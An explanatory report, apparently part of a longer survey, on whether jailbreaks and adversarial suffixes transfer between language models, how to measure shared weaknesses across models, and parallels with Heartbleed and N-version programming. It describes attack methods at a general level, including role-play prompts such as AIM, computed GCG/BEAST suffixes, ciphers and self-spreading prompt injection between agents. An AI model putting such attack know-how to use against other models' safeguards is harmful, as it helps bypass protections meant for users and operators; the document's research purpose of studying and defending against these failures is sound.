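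Models that share no data or weights may still fail alike because their safety training has the same gap. Angell recalls that AIM, a well-known role-play prompt, worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models, among them Qwen 2.5 7B and probably the Gemma 2 models, which Alibaba and Google built separately. The simplest explanation is that these two developers' safety training didn't cover AIM, while other developers' training did.

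### Distillation between developers

Developers train models on other models' answers, sometimes openly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on answers from its own model, R1. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check its accusation.

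Even if the accusation is true, these companies' models may not have inherited Claude's weaknesses. A company that copies a closed model usually gets only its text. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, students that learned from text picked up much less of the teacher's preference when the teacher was a different model than when it was the same model. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, the preference carried over in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. Developers can get these probabilities from their own models or from open ones, but rarely from a rival's closed model.

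High transfer from Claude to the model of a company accused of copying it wouldn't prove copying either. In the Arena, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred well to every other model, whoever had built it. A fair test would compare attacks that worked on Claude with equally strong attacks that worked on another robust model, and check whether the Claude attacks transferred unusually well to the suspected copy. If several developers copy the same model, all of their models may share its weaknesses.

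### A common task

A rival explanation, which does not require shared data or weights, is that models fail alike because they do the same job and face the same conflict between helping and refusing. Every developer trains its assistant to follow instructions in human language and to be helpful unless a request seems harmful. If an attacker finds a convincing way to make a harmful request look legitimate, it might work on any such assistant.

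This fits the finding that dissimilar models can still share failures. It also explains why, in the Angell experiments, persona-style attacks transferred far more often than ciphers, such as removing the vowels from a request. Angell and colleagues attribute this difference to representations, since natural language uses what models have in common and ciphers rely on each model's quirks. Another possible reason is that a cipher works only on a model that can decode it and still give a useful answer, while any assistant can understand a story. *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, reports that a direction extracted from a model's activations for one type of jailbreak also helped to block quite different types. That suggests a common mechanism within a model, though not necessarily one that other models share.

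Shared representations are also hard to separate from a common task, because learning the same task from human text may itself give models similar representations. Neighbour overlap could then predict transfer without causing it. The distillation experiments were meant to rule this out, so the missing control is a serious gap. If training on any capable assistant's answers improved transfer to all the others, the common task would be the better explanation.

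But the common task doesn't explain why a meaningless computed suffix works better on versions of its own source model than on other assistants with the same job. For these suffixes, common ancestry is the more convincing cause, and their near-total failure on GPT-5 and Claude fits that. For attacks in ordinary language, the common task probably accounts for much of the transfer, but ancestry may also contribute, as it seemed to between OpenAI's two open models in *ContextualJailbreak*.

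## How can overlap in the weaknesses of many models be measured?

An attacker who wants to disrupt many products at once needs to know how few attacks would break most of the models behind them. An attack success rate for each model doesn't show whether the same attacks work on all of them. A transfer rate for each pair of models is more informative, but it still doesn't give that number. In this invented example, an attacker tries four attacks on each of two groups of three models.

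| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 breaks | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| Attack 2 breaks | Models 1 and 3 | Model 1 |
| Attack 3 breaks | Models 2 and 3 | Model 2 |
| Attack 4 breaks | None | Model 3 |

In both groups, two of the four attacks work on each model, and any two models share exactly one of those attacks. The success rate on each model and the transfer rate between any two models are therefore 50% in both groups. But one attack is enough to break every model in group Y, while it takes two to break every model in group X.

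*Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorts prompts into 625 cells and counts how many of five models failed in each. All five failed in 28 cells, and exactly one failed in 64. For each pair of models, it also divides the number of cells where both failed by the number where at least one did. This ratio was 0.69 for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 and between 0.48 and 0.56 for every other pair, including pairs of Claude models. However, a cell can hold many prompts, so all five models may fail in the same cell even if no single prompt works on all of them.

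### Counting the attacks

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure that counts the attacks an attacker would need. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a given share of a group, divided by the number of models in it. For M models and a share of 1 − δ,

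SAR₁₋δ = (1/M) × min |V|,

where V can be any set of permitted attacks that together break at least (1 − δ)M models. If no set breaks enough of them, SAR is 1 by definition.

Suppose attack A breaks models 1, 2 and 3 in a group of four, B breaks 3 and 4, and C breaks only 4. No single attack breaks all four, but A and B together do, so SAR is 2/4 = 0.5. A alone breaks three quarters of the group, so SAR at that share is 1/4 = 0.25.

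The lowest possible SAR is 1/M, which makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. A value of 0.25 means one attack for a group of four models but two for a group of eight. A value of 1 can mean that every model needs its own attack, or that the attacker can't break enough of the models. Researchers calculate SAR for one harmful request at a time and then average it over many requests, so it doesn't show whether an attack is universal.

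Differences in attack strength alone could explain a low SAR, as they could the asymmetry in the Arena, so a low SAR doesn't prove that the models share a specific flaw. An attack strong enough to break the most robust model would break the whole group and give a SAR of 1/M. The images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised on eight models would also give those models a SAR of 1/8, although the images failed on every model outside the group.

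### The greedy estimate

Finding the fewest attacks that cover every model is difficult mainly because nobody has a complete list of attacks. If an attacker had one, choosing the fewest from it would be the set-cover problem. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but it is easy with six or eight models.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It looks for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats on the rest until it has broken enough models. If a search over all the remaining models fails, it tries to attack one of them alone, and drops that model if this fails too.

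Taking the best attack at each step can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2, 4 and 5 in a group of six, another breaks 1, 2 and 3, and a third breaks 4, 5 and 6. The greedy search picks the first because it breaks the most models, then needs the other two to break models 3 and 6, although those two alone would have broken all six.

There is a limit to this waste. Suppose that k\* attacks would be enough and that r models remain. Those k\* attacks cover all r models, so at least one of them covers r/k\* or more. If each search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction α of the number the best attack would break, the remainder shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − α/k\* at every step. The greedy count k̂ therefore satisfies

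k\* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k\*,

where τ is the number of models to break. To break all of eight models, a perfect search (α = 1) needs at most 3.1 times the true minimum, and one with α = 0.5 at most 5.2 times. That isn't much help in practice, since the greedy search never uses more than eight attacks on eight models anyway.

The quality of the search matters more, because a weak search makes a group look more diverse than it is. If the search missed A in the four-model example but found separate attacks on models 1 and 2, it would use those two and B, and the result would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. If it found nothing, the result would be 1, as if the models had no weaknesses in common. Nobody can observe α, because that would require knowing the best possible attack. When SAR falls after training, the reason may be that the search happens to suit the new models better.

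### Digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on groups of 20 networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks in the least diverse group differed only in their random starting points, while those in the most diverse group also differed in training data and architecture. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range, SAR was much higher in the most diverse group.

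Next, a teacher network labelled 240,000 images of digits, and the researchers trained 20 diverse students on these labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the students fell substantially, while the attacks' success rate against individual students barely changed. This is the paper's best evidence that overlap can grow without the models becoming weaker. But it doesn't show that the teacher caused the change, because the students had originally trained on different samples and now all trained on the same images. These images also come with correct labels, so training a second group of students on those labels would separate the effect of the teacher from that of the data.

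*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a further problem with image tests. A large distortion can make many classifiers fail by damaging the picture, even if they share no adversarial weakness. The digit experiment counted any change of prediction as a success, so it needed a comparison with random noise of the same size, like the one Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013.

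### Language models

Each attack on the language models was a 30-token suffix. A generator trained on GCG suffixes supplied the first 20 tokens, and a search called BEAST added the last 10, keeping the suffixes that made the remaining models most likely to comply. The table shows the number of attacks needed to break every model in a group, averaged across 100 harmful requests.

| Stage | Six models | Eight models |
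|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 | 5.408 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 3.072 | 4.072 |
| After further training on Claude's answers | 1.728 | 3.824 |

Over both stages, SAR fell by 46.9% in the smaller group of six models and 29.4% in the larger group of eight. Most of the fall came from Claude's answers in the smaller group and from R1's in the larger. Claude's answers always came second, so the experiment doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two teachers. At the start, breaking half of the models took an average of only 1.2 attacks in the smaller group and 2.0 in the larger. By the end, it took 1.0 and 1.4.

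The researchers also tracked SAR in a third group, of ten small models, during training on R1's answers. With a target of 85% of the models, SAR fell by 15.0%, while average individual robustness (one minus the attack success rate) fell by 5.3%.

The paper is inconsistent about which Claude model supplied the answers. The main experiments and the results table list Opus 4.6, so the figures above are most likely for that version, but the introduction and appendix mention Opus 4.5. Some of the confusion may come from a separate test in the appendix, which used models that other people had fine-tuned on text attributed to Opus 4.5.

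### A common teacher, or weaker refusals?

Training on a common teacher may have given these models more shared weaknesses, but it may also have made each one easier to break. Either effect would lower SAR. Suppose six models fail independently, with the same chance of failure for every attack, and the attacker counts only attacks that break a new model. Breaking all six takes 3.0 attacks on average if that chance is 50%, and 1.9 if it is 80%. A general loss of robustness could therefore produce most of the fall in SAR from 3.072 to 1.728 without any increase in overlap.

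The result for the ten small models is not enough to rule this out. SAR fell further than individual robustness, but the two percentages are on different scales. If ten models fail independently and the chance of failure rises from 5% to 10%, individual robustness falls by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break nine of the ten falls by about 11%, from 8.0 to 7.1. At higher success rates, robustness falls by more than the number of attacks. In the six-model example, robustness falls by 60% and the number of attacks by 38%. How much can be inferred about overlap from the 15.0% therefore depends on how easy the models were to break at the start.

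Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also count a model as broken if it answers the plain request without any attack, so weaker refusals lower SAR directly. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 new versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by people with no teacher model involved, caused a rise of this size in 18 of 21 light fine-tunes of seven of the models. Mathematics word problems did so in only one of the models. Changing only the random seed could shift compliance by up to 26 points.

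In every version, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request. The separation shrank just before the answer began, and it shrank most in the versions that complied most. If fine-tuning weakens the same step between recognising harm and refusing in many models, they might become vulnerable to the same attacks without a common teacher.

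There are reasons to suspect this in the six-model group. The paper's appendix lists the starting models as base models without safety training. A base model may fail to give a harmful answer because it is poor at answering any request, so training on R1's answers could lower SAR just by making the models better at answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on about 800,000 of R1's answers and documented no safety training for them. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation made the models less safe than the ones DeepSeek started from.

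To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers could train three groups of models on answers to the same prompts: one on a common teacher's answers, one on answers from a different teacher for each model, and one on answers written by people. If the first group needed fewer attacks than the others at similar individual success rates, the common teacher would be the likely cause. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report no such control. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studies a refusal planted in a teacher and set off by a trigger string, and compares that teacher's students with students that had no teacher.

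Researchers could also test for overlap without extra training, which would take less compute. They could run a fixed list of attacks on every model, count each model's successes, and then randomly reassign those successes among the attacks. If the real results gave a lower SAR than the shuffled ones, the models' weaknesses would overlap more than their success rates alone imply.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a teacher passes on narrow weaknesses through its text. The teachers in that study refused almost every time they saw a trigger. Students trained on their text picked up broader traits but little of this behaviour. A natural weakness to one kind of suffix may not behave like a planted trigger, but if it does, weaker refusals become the more likely explanation for the fall in SAR.

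### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Researchers can also measure overlap with a fixed set of prompts, which avoids a search that may suit some models better than others. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 datasets, then ran the same safety training on each model twice, with different random seeds. They took 20 replies from each of the 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they then correlated the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt.

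| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pre-training run | 0.984 |
| Pre-training data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, and the error in these estimates would lower the correlation even between identical models. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how closely each model's results from one half of its replies matched those from the other half.

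Sharing a training run increased the correlation between models much more than sharing only the data, which added little. Even when the researchers repeated a run from the same seed, the new models correlated with the old ones at only about 0.84, because small differences in computation had changed the course of training. The best of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. However, the data explained about half of the variation in how often models failed overall. Two groups of models can therefore differ in average robustness without differing much in which prompts break them, and comparing their SAR would mix these two kinds of difference.

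The correlations of around 0.8 between different runs may be high partly because every model in the study had the same architecture and nearly all had the same safety training. Some templates and requests are also harder for any model to resist. When the researchers removed the effects of template and request from a subset of the prompts, the gap between same-run and same-data pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Their automated judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed a similar gap. It isn't clear whether the pattern holds for much larger models.

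### Ordinary mistakes

There is far more data on how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Agreement was higher when two models came from the same company or had the same architecture, and when both were more accurate. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection.

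Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also adjusted for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply by being right. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the value expected from unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so c_exp is 0.653. If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

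Measured overlap depends on how much agreement is expected by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both studies' approaches, allowing some questions to be harder than others. Two unrelated models that answer every easy question correctly and half of the hard ones will agree more often than their overall accuracies predict. With this adjustment, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected. But the adjustment can also hide real overlap, because questions that expose a blind spot shared by every model will just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the researchers compared them only with each other, but their similarity reappeared as other companies' models were added.

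The same problem affects forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every model's error the same way. Even two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared mistakes. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made strongly correlated errors when estimating quantities, but models from the same family weren't detectably more alike than others.

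Two models could give the same wrong answers on every benchmark and still have no successful attack in common. A benchmark samples questions written to test knowledge or reasoning, whereas an attacker searches an enormous number of possible inputs for the few that work. Tempting wrong answers and gaps in human knowledge can cause shared benchmark mistakes, but a jailbreak has to overcome safety training, which developers add later and in different ways.

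The trends don't match either. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, while the success rate of GCG suffixes transferred from open models fell almost to zero on the strongest closed models. A direct test would measure both kinds of overlap in the same models and check whether pairs of models that make the same ordinary mistakes also share more successful attacks than would be expected from each model's robustness.

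## How far does the comparison with Heartbleed hold?

The comparison with Heartbleed works well for products that run the same model, but much less well for models that different developers trained. Heartbleed was a flaw in one piece of code that a large share of the web's servers ran. Separately trained models have no such piece in common, so a text that misleads two of them must exploit something each learned on its own. A closer precedent for these models is an experiment from the 1980s in which programmers working independently made some of the same mistakes.

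### A missing length check

OpenSSL is a library of cryptographic code that many web servers use for encrypted connections. Its heartbeat feature lets either computer in a connection check that the other is still there. The first computer sends some data and a number giving the data's length, and the second sends the same data back.

Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL never compared a request's stated length with its actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes and claim to have sent 64 kilobytes. The server would return those bytes followed by whatever came next in its memory, up to the stated length. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that the returned memory could include passwords and the private key with which a site proves its identity. The fix discards any request whose stated length exceeds its actual length.

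OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012 and announced the flaw and its fix on 7 April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24% to 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at that point. The range is wide because they could not start scanning until two days later, after many sites had installed the fix. They got the upper figure by assuming that every site with the heartbeat feature and a commonly affected type of server had been vulnerable, and the lower one by counting only sites with other features that had arrived in the same version of OpenSSL. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

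Five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable after 22 hours and none after 48. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after about two months. The flaw also affected printers, firewalls and security cameras.

Installing the patch did not protect sites whose keys had already been stolen. A careful operator also had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it and revoke the old one. Of the sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10.1% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same key, which made the replacement useless. Dumitraș (2014) describes another study, in which owners had replaced just under 27% of vulnerable certificates after three weeks. The 10.1% figure is probably lower because it leaves out operators who fixed everything in the first two days.

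### The argument against monoculture

The idea that shared software is dangerous is older than Heartbleed. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published by a trade association that had long warned about Microsoft's market power, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows then made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads fastest when the machines run the same software. Spare computers protect against random faults, but if they run the same software, the worm will reach them too. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different software would help, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry.

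Schneier, one of the seven co-authors, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thinks the original argument played down the downsides of diversity, because a team of experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Two systems also add little diversity, and a network that contains both is exposed to the flaws of both.

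Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, had opposed the argument from the start. In a mailing-list post that appears to be his, archived by SecLists, he calls the whole concept of software monoculture ridiculous and warns that administration costs soar as systems become more varied. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer in 2004 and argued that attackers would learn to attack both halves of a divided market. He added that the Slammer worm had caused great disruption after infecting less than 0.2% of machines, so halving the number of potential victims might achieve little. The blogger who covered the event in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate* agreed with Geer about the danger and with Charney that nobody had a convincing remedy.

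Charney's point about attacking both halves is stronger for language models. An attacker who wants to break into both Windows and Linux usually has to write two programs, but an adversarial prompt may work on a second model with no extra effort. Schneier's point about local differences also applies. In the *CounterSteer* replay, two short warnings in the instructions made transfer much rarer.

Most of these attacks, though, don't spread by themselves as worms do. A jailbreak affects only one conversation, and similarly, a server that leaked its memory through Heartbleed didn't go on to attack others. A prompt injection could spread if it got an agent to pass the same text on to other agents, and Geer's argument would then apply more directly.

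### Separately trained models

Every server that Heartbleed affected ran the same faulty OpenSSL code. Servers that used a different library, such as GnuTLS, were safe because the mistake was not in the standard that describes how the heartbeat should work. A flaw in a standard is worse, since it affects every program that follows the standard. Durumeric and colleagues attribute two of OpenSSL's past vulnerabilities to flaws in standards and the rest to faulty code.

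Coding mistakes and flaws in a standard both have rough counterparts among adversarial prompts. A computed suffix that works only on the source model and closely related models resembles a coding mistake, and switching to an unrelated model usually stops it from working. A persuasive role-play may be more like a flaw in the standard, since it could work on any assistant that does the same job.

Exposure is also less certain. Heartbleed's malformed request worked reliably on any server with the flaw, wherever it had first been tried. Adversarial prompts transfer only some of the time, and mostly from robust models to weaker ones. A site that moved from OpenSSL to GnuTLS escaped Heartbleed completely, but a company that moves from a robust model to a weak one may keep most of the old model's weaknesses and add many more.

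OpenSSL's maintainers fixed Heartbleed with one patch, and a programmer can read the new check and see that it stops every request with a false length. No one can write a similar patch for language models in general. Each developer has to retrain its own model, which makes the model more likely to refuse an adversarial prompt but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse every rewording.

Repairs can reach users faster with closed models, because their developers run them and a single update can protect every customer the same day. OpenSSL depended on a vast number of operators to install the new version, and some never did. Geer and colleagues give a similar example from Windows, where the Slammer worm used a flaw whose repair had already been available for six months. Open-weight models are closer to OpenSSL in this respect, because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

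A version number was enough to show whether a copy of OpenSSL was affected. Netcraft, an internet monitoring company, reported that the flaw was in versions 1.0.1 through 1.0.1f and a test version of 1.0.2, and that 1.0.1g fixed it. Researchers could also check a server from outside by sending a harmless malformed request that only a vulnerable server would answer, though a bug in how the scanner handled timeouts made this test miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. Durumeric and colleagues used their scans to find servers that were still vulnerable and wrote to the operators, which increased the rate of patching by 47%.

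Nobody can list the models vulnerable to an adversarial prompt by looking at model names. Somebody has to run the attack on each model many times and judge the replies. An attack that fails once may still work on the next try or after a small change in wording. A result for the model alone may not apply to a product built on it, because the operator may have added instructions that make it more or less vulnerable.

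### Products that share a model

Many products literally share a component, because different companies build on the same closed model or run unmodified copies of the same open-weight model. An attack that works on one of these products will often work on the others, though chance and each product's own instructions can change the result. The comparison with Heartbleed is good here because the model's name works like a version number and its developer can prepare one repair for everybody.

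Fine-tuned models are harder to repair than software that used OpenSSL. Tan and colleagues found that attacks computed on a released model transfer better to its fine-tuned versions than attacks computed on an unrelated model do. If the original developer releases a more robust model, each company that fine-tuned the old one has to fine-tune and test the new one before it can switch, which is much more work than installing a new version of OpenSSL was.

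Sharing can also be hard to see from the outside. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) discusses software companies that use language models to write, check and attack code. He lists things these models might share, including training data, base weights, a teacher model, safety training and surrounding tools. An established engineering standard requires the people who verify a program to be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developer, but two companies could fully meet that standard while licensing the same model. Ghanem hypothesizes that such models fail together in all three jobs, but he reports no experiment of his own.

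Filters are another shared component. If several products use the same filter with the same settings, a text that gets past it in one product should get past it in all of them. This removes only one layer of defence, because the attacker must still get past the model's own defences in each product.

Common safety data could produce shared gaps in a less direct way. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study several classifiers trained on one dataset and ask how likely it is that all of them misclassify the same input. Suppose that a rare kind of input makes up a share p of all cases, and the dataset has n randomly chosen examples. The probability that the dataset contains none of the rare kind is

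(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a rare kind of example makes up 0.1% of the data, the chance that a training set contains none of it is about 37% for 1,000 examples and 0.7% for 5,000. When the rare kind is missing, the training set provides no evidence about it, and all the classifiers may get it wrong. Training more classifiers on the same examples won't help then, but it can help when the data do contain the evidence and a classifier failed only because of an unlucky random choice during training.

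This may be what happened with the AIM role-play, which worked on models from two developers. But developers deliberately choose their safety examples and attackers their prompts, so the formula can't predict how often this will happen.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. The versions would run side by side, and a majority vote would decide the output. This method, N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

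Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with one another. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

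The shared mistakes came from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think the specification was to blame.

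Differences in difficulty are enough to produce joint failures, even if the programmers have nothing else in common. Ghanem gives the formula, following a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. If b(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that two systems fail on input x, then the probability that both fail is

E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all inputs and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two systems tend to find the same inputs hard. Suppose that neither program ever fails on half of the inputs, and each fails 20% of the time on the other half. Both have an average failure rate of 10%. They fail together on 4% of the hard inputs, which is 2% of all inputs and twice what their averages suggest.

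Knight and Leveson's result concerned one small program. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

### The same experiment with coding agents

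Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They asked 23 language models to each write the program from the original specification in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million further tests. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed, compared with an expected 115 such tests if the programs had failed independently.

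The ratio is about 4 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in 1986, but that doesn't mean the agents were more independent. Within each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 tests, between 17 and 155 times as many as expected. Combining the languages made the expected number much higher, since more pairs could fail by chance, but added only ten joint failures. The agents mostly shared one mistake. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents, in different languages, failed on exactly the same tests.

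Ron and colleagues also took majority votes within every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because a single bad program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting could not remove an error that most members of a group shared.

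*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a broader study, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages. On ordinary tests, about two thirds of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages or ways of prompting.

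Groups of five programs from a single model gained less from voting than mixed groups did, only 24% of what independence would allow, but were more reliable overall (94% versus 91%). This may be because the researchers first discarded programs that failed basic checks, which left the stronger models with more programs to form groups from. Either way, a large gain from diversity doesn't necessarily make a mixed group more reliable than a uniform group of strong members.

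These experiments are a better guide to separately trained models than Heartbleed, because they show that systems can share failures without sharing code. But Knight and Leveson used random inputs, and two or more programs failed together on only about 0.13% of them. An attacker searches deliberately and may need only one input that breaks every system, even if such inputs are one in a million.

### Five models that each fail 10% of the time

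How much shared failures matter depends on how much harm the failures cause. Suppose five products each run on a language model, and a given attack has a 10% chance of working on each. If the models fail independently, the attack breaks all five products with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the models are identical and always fail together, the probability is 1 in 10. The expected number of broken products is 0.5 in both cases.

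In the middle column of the table, the models share a small weakness. The attack breaks all five models in 1% of cases, and otherwise they fail independently. Each model's failure rate is still 10%.

| | Independent | Small common weakness | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number broken | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one broken | 41% | 39% | 10% |
| All five broken | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

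The common weakness accounts for only a tenth of each model's failures, but it makes all the models 1,000 times as likely to fail at once. Evidence that models mostly fail in different ways therefore doesn't rule out a serious joint failure. The first two columns would be hard to tell apart with most tests, unless they measured how often all the models failed at once.

In the second row, sharing is safer, because somebody who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one model to answer. The attack succeeds on at least one model 41% of the time when the five models are independent, but only 10% of the time when they are identical. Variety helps the attacker in this kind of misuse, much as Schneier warned that a mixed network is exposed to the flaws of all its parts.

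Variety protects people in other situations. A hospital that can switch to a second assistant when the first fails needs the two to fail at different times. So does a company that uses one model to check another's actions. A shared weakness also helps an attacker who wants to disrupt many services at once, which is the risk that systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) tries to measure. But for harms that add up, such as separate thefts from each product's customers, the expected loss is the same however much the failures overlap.

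### Lessons from hiring

Economists and philosophers have debated similar questions about algorithms that screen job applicants. They worry that when employers share an algorithm, an applicant it misjudges will have no second chance. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each employer and still leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgments would. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure how often separate systems with shared components reject the same people.

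Raghavan has since co-written a sceptical reply. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that an employer who rejects you usually hires somebody else, who then stops competing for the remaining jobs. If all the employers share one ranking and you come second in it, you will miss the first job and get the next one. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. For example, with three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether the employers share a ranking or use separate ones.

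This reply doesn't carry over to adversarial prompts, because the number of successful attacks isn't fixed. An attack that breaks one model doesn't leave fewer opportunities for other attacks. Hedden and Raghavan consider a similar case, in which employers hire everyone who scores above a threshold. Using different algorithms would then give more people a job, but only because there would be more jobs. The number of successful attacks can vary in the same way, so a lack of variety among models can produce many failures at once.

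Their other arguments are more relevant. They note that problems may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses one algorithm, which is also the main argument for repairing a single popular model thoroughly. They accept that several algorithms can be better than one because each brings different information, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. They add that one could combine all the algorithms into a single system that does at least as well as using them separately, although this may not be practical.

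### When the alternatives are weaker

The alternatives to the most robust language model are often much weaker. In the Arena, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose the gap is smaller, with the best model failing 2% of the time and five alternatives each failing 10% of the time, independently of one another. If five products all use the best model, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and all five fail together 2% of the time. If each product uses a different alternative, the expected number rises to 0.5, but all five fail together only 0.001% of the time.

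To compare these options, let each broken product cost 1, and let a total failure cost an extra L on top of that. The expected costs are then

- 0.1 + 0.02L with one strong model, and
- 0.5 + 0.00001L with five weaker ones.

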